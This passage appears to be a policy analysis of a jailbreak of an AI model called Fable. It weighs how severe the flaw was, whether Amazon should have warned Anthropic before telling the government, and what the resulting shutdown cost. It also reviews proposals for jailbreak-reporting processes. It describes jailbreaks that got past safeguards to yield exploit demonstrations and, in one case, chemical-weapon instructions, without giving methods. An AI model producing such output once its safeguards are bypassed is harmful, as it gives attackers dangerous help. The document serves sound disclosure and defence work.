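Anthropic's later tests suggest the flaw was minor. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new and would rate 0 on the severity scale Anthropic drafted afterwards.

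Moussouris broadly agrees. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used only vulnerabilities that were already known or that they had planted themselves, and that the paper discussed no new ones in real code. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the concerns centred on proofs of concept, pieces of code that show a vulnerability is real. Security teams routinely write them to understand and fix flaws.

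This evidence has gaps. Researchers often test on known or planted vulnerabilities because they need to know the right answers, so using them doesn't show that the technique would fail on unknown ones. Anthropic selected Moussouris to read the paper, and by her account the other experts who signed an open letter against the controls hadn't read it. The government ran its own tests but hasn't published them. The public evidence therefore doesn't settle how severe the flaw was, though it points towards a minor one.

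Amazon also had to judge the flaw before any of this was known. Anthropic had repeatedly said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release to the public. Fable was safer than Mythos because of its safeguards, so anyone who found a gap in them had good reason to worry. Under the decision rule for weighing a warning, even a small chance that the gap exposed Mythos's full abilities would justify a provisional notice to Anthropic. Amazon could have reduced the uncertainty by running the same tests on more models. Moussouris says Amazon's researchers did test one of Anthropic's Opus models, but Amazon hasn't said what it concluded from the comparison.

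The technique clearly worked, since Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and then trained a classifier to block it. People still disagree about whether it exposed a flaw. Moussouris says the model was doing defensive work that it should do. Anthropic says the behaviour fell within its safety margin of probably harmless requests. On that view, the filters missed something they were meant to block only as a precaution. Amazon could therefore be sure of what the model had done and still be wrong about how dangerous it was.

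### Cost and usefulness

A private warning to Anthropic would have taken Amazon almost no effort and carried little risk, since its researchers had already written up their results and the two companies were in regular contact. Reporting to the government was much riskier because of Amazon's financial stake in Anthropic. GeekWire reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more. Fortune (2026), which gives different figures for the stake, attributes more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter to Anthropic.

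These sums make it less likely that Amazon wanted to hurt Anthropic, but they don't rule out a commercial motive. AI Central's *Investor and Informant* points out that Amazon also sells AI models that compete with Anthropic's, and the order affected none of them. Fortune's charitable explanation is that what the researchers saw in Fable unnerved them. Nobody outside Amazon can be sure of its motive, but the motive wouldn't change whether Amazon owed Anthropic a warning.

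The new classifier shows that Anthropic could act on a warning. It is less clear that the fix made anyone safer. If attackers could get the same help from eight other models, blocking it in Fable would hardly slow them down. Moussouris argued that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was wrong if she meant that Anthropic couldn't block the technique, but the extra false alarms partly support her second point.

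Anthropic says the many other models that could do the same thing did it without a bypass, so the technique didn't get past any safeguard in them. Amazon would therefore have had nothing to report to their developers, unless it thought they should start blocking such requests.

### Other finders, and Amazon's ties to Anthropic

Other companies also called the government, but unless Amazon had confirmation, it couldn't have relied on them to tell Anthropic, even if they had found the same technique. CNAS writes that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable, but Axios reports only that those companies called officials. At least six companies contacted the government that week, and only Amazon is publicly reported to have contacted Anthropic.

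Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, its cloud host and a fellow member of the Frontier Model Forum. It was among the first companies to receive Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing vulnerabilities before attackers find them. Given these ties, Anthropic could reasonably expect Amazon to tell it about a serious jailbreak.

It is harder to show that Anthropic relied on that expectation. The Forum's agreement covers jailbreaks but leaves sharing voluntary, and the public hasn't seen any contract terms between the two companies about reporting flaws. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable's safeguards in the month before launch, so there is no sign that it tested less because it counted on Amazon. If Herrera and Nolan are right that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, Amazon met the expectation anyway. Nothing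 public suggests that Amazon had promised to tell Anthropic before telling officials, or not to tell officials at all.

Amazon may also have had a host's duty to restrict the model on its own service. In its June announcement, Anthropic mentioned re-enabling Fable on Amazon's cloud, so Amazon had apparently been supplying the model to customers. It isn't publicly known whether Amazon's managers considered restricting it.

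### Whether a report to government can replace a warning

Telling officials was not enough to warn Anthropic. Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and that the letter contained no specific details. If its engineers had known only what officials told them, they would have had 90 minutes to respond to a flaw that nobody had properly described. Officials may consider the details secret or not understand them well enough to pass them on, so a finder that wants the flaw repaired has to tell the developer directly.

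The public record doesn't show that Amazon had any of the usual reasons to tell a government as well, such as an imminent attack or a developer that won't or can't remove the danger. The suspicion about a China-linked group is attributed to the government, not to Amazon, and Anthropic's alleged refusal came after Jassy's call. There is no report that Anthropic had already rejected a warning from Amazon.

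Amazon may have had other reasons for telling the government. If officials had asked for its opinion of Fable, it should have answered honestly, because hiding a known flaw would have misled them about the danger. Bessent was also worried that attackers could use models like Mythos against the financial system, and he could urge banks to prepare, which Anthropic's engineers couldn't do by changing a filter. But neither reason would have prevented Amazon from telling Anthropic the same thing on the same day.

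### When a report may lead to a shutdown

The government, not Amazon, chose the export controls, and Herrera and Nolan say it is unclear whether Jassy expected them. They think he almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration, which had earlier labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models. Whoever finds a flaw is partly responsible for the consequences they could foresee of reporting it. Someone who smells gas in an office block should report it even though the fire brigade may empty the building, but they should also say whether they noticed a faint smell by the bins or heard a pipe hissing.

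A finder should first consider what a shutdown would prevent. Suppose, using invented figures, that the expected harm from a flaw is $50 million if the model stays online until the developer repairs it, and that each day offline costs users $2 million. An 18-day shutdown, about as long as Fable's, would cost users $36 million, which would be worthwhile if attackers couldn't get the same help elsewhere. But if they could get 90% of it from other models, the shutdown would prevent only $5 million of harm and would cost more than that by the third day.

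The comparison with other models is therefore among the most useful things a finder can give officials. Jassy reportedly said that his concern extended to other companies' models, which was fair to Anthropic. But an administration official told Axios that the government didn't consider those models national security threats, because they were less capable than Mythos. That judgement was about the models as a whole. To judge whether a shutdown would help, officials also needed to know whether this particular technique got anything out of Fable that people couldn't get elsewhere.

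The finder should also tell officials whether it competes with the developer or owns part of it, and whether a narrower measure, such as a temporary filter, would contain the danger.

A shutdown harms people who never see the jailbreak. Nolan reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable before it went offline. Security teams lost a tool for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, while attackers could keep using other models, as Luta Security pointed out after Fable returned.

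None of this would justify concealing a dangerous flaw from a government that needs to know about it. If a model really is giving the public help with devastating attacks, a shutdown may be the right response, and whoever finds the flaw shouldn't play down the facts to avoid one. The risk of a shutdown also doesn't excuse keeping the flaw from the developer, which can repair the model without taking it offline.

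But an overreaction can discourage later reports, because a company that finds a flaw may hesitate to tell officials if it can't predict what they will do. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government, according to Nolan. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees were joking that their company had "snitched".

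### Proposals since June

CNAS published its proposals on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to meet model developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The two agencies would also run a standing process for jailbreak reports, in which they would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other developers' models, assess its severity, share information within the government and authorise public disclosure.

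CNAS would judge severity by four things:

- **Universality.** Whether the jailbreak works for a single request, for many in one field, or across several fields.
- **Depth.** Whether it works only in a single exchange, or also in a long conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself.
- **Unlocks.** How dangerous the resulting answers are, and whether people could already get them elsewhere.
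- **Diffusion.** How many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

The government would then match its response to the result. It could seek a fix for a minor jailbreak, restrict a model to users with verified identities if the danger were greater, and cut off public access in the worst cases.

Testing other developers' models would have addressed the main factual dispute about Fable, ideally before anyone decided to take it offline. The proposal is less clear about when the developer would receive the evidence. If disclosure needed the agencies' authorisation, a delay could also leave a finder unable to inform the public, so the process would need deadlines.

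Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August article in AI Frontiers focuses on outsiders who try to report flaws to developers. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes for reporting jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements that may prevent them from warning other developers whose models have the same flaw.

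They want those agreements to keep dangerous details confidential but let researchers notify governments and other affected developers, and publish a general account after the flaw is repaired or a deadline passes. Developers would accept reports all year and share data on jailbreaks with one another. If a researcher disagreed with a developer's severity rating, an independent expert could review it, and the developer would have to publish how often it overruled such experts.

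In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. It would set a period of secrecy for developers to make repairs, pay researchers from a fund supported by the developers, and publish statistics on how long repairs took. In a case like Fable's, Anthropic and the government would have received the same evidence simultaneously. The clearinghouse couldn't stop a government from ordering a shutdown during the period of secrecy, but officials would have an independent assessment before they decided.

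Anthropic has adopted some of these ideas for cybersecurity. It published its draft severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and opened a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. The programme doesn't pay, and it doesn't cover jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons, so the invented laboratory couldn't use it for a flaw like the one it found.

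Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports, and would begin temporary measures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind. It committed to notifying the government about significant jailbreaks and to letting officials test the safeguards it builds in response. If it keeps these commitments, a finder whose report Anthropic takes seriously will have less reason to go to the government separately.

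The government has moved more slowly on a process for jailbreaks. People familiar with the talks told Axios in early July that a framework for approving future models still needed a lot of work. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that by then the administration had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Later in July, the White House launched a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, which Moussouris describes as covering open-source software and critical infrastructure. It could receive a report about a flaw that Fable found in a program, but its stated purpose doesn't cover jailbreaks of Fable itself. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool from Longpre and colleagues, can send a report about a model to CERT/CC, but developers don't have to act on the reports it sends them.
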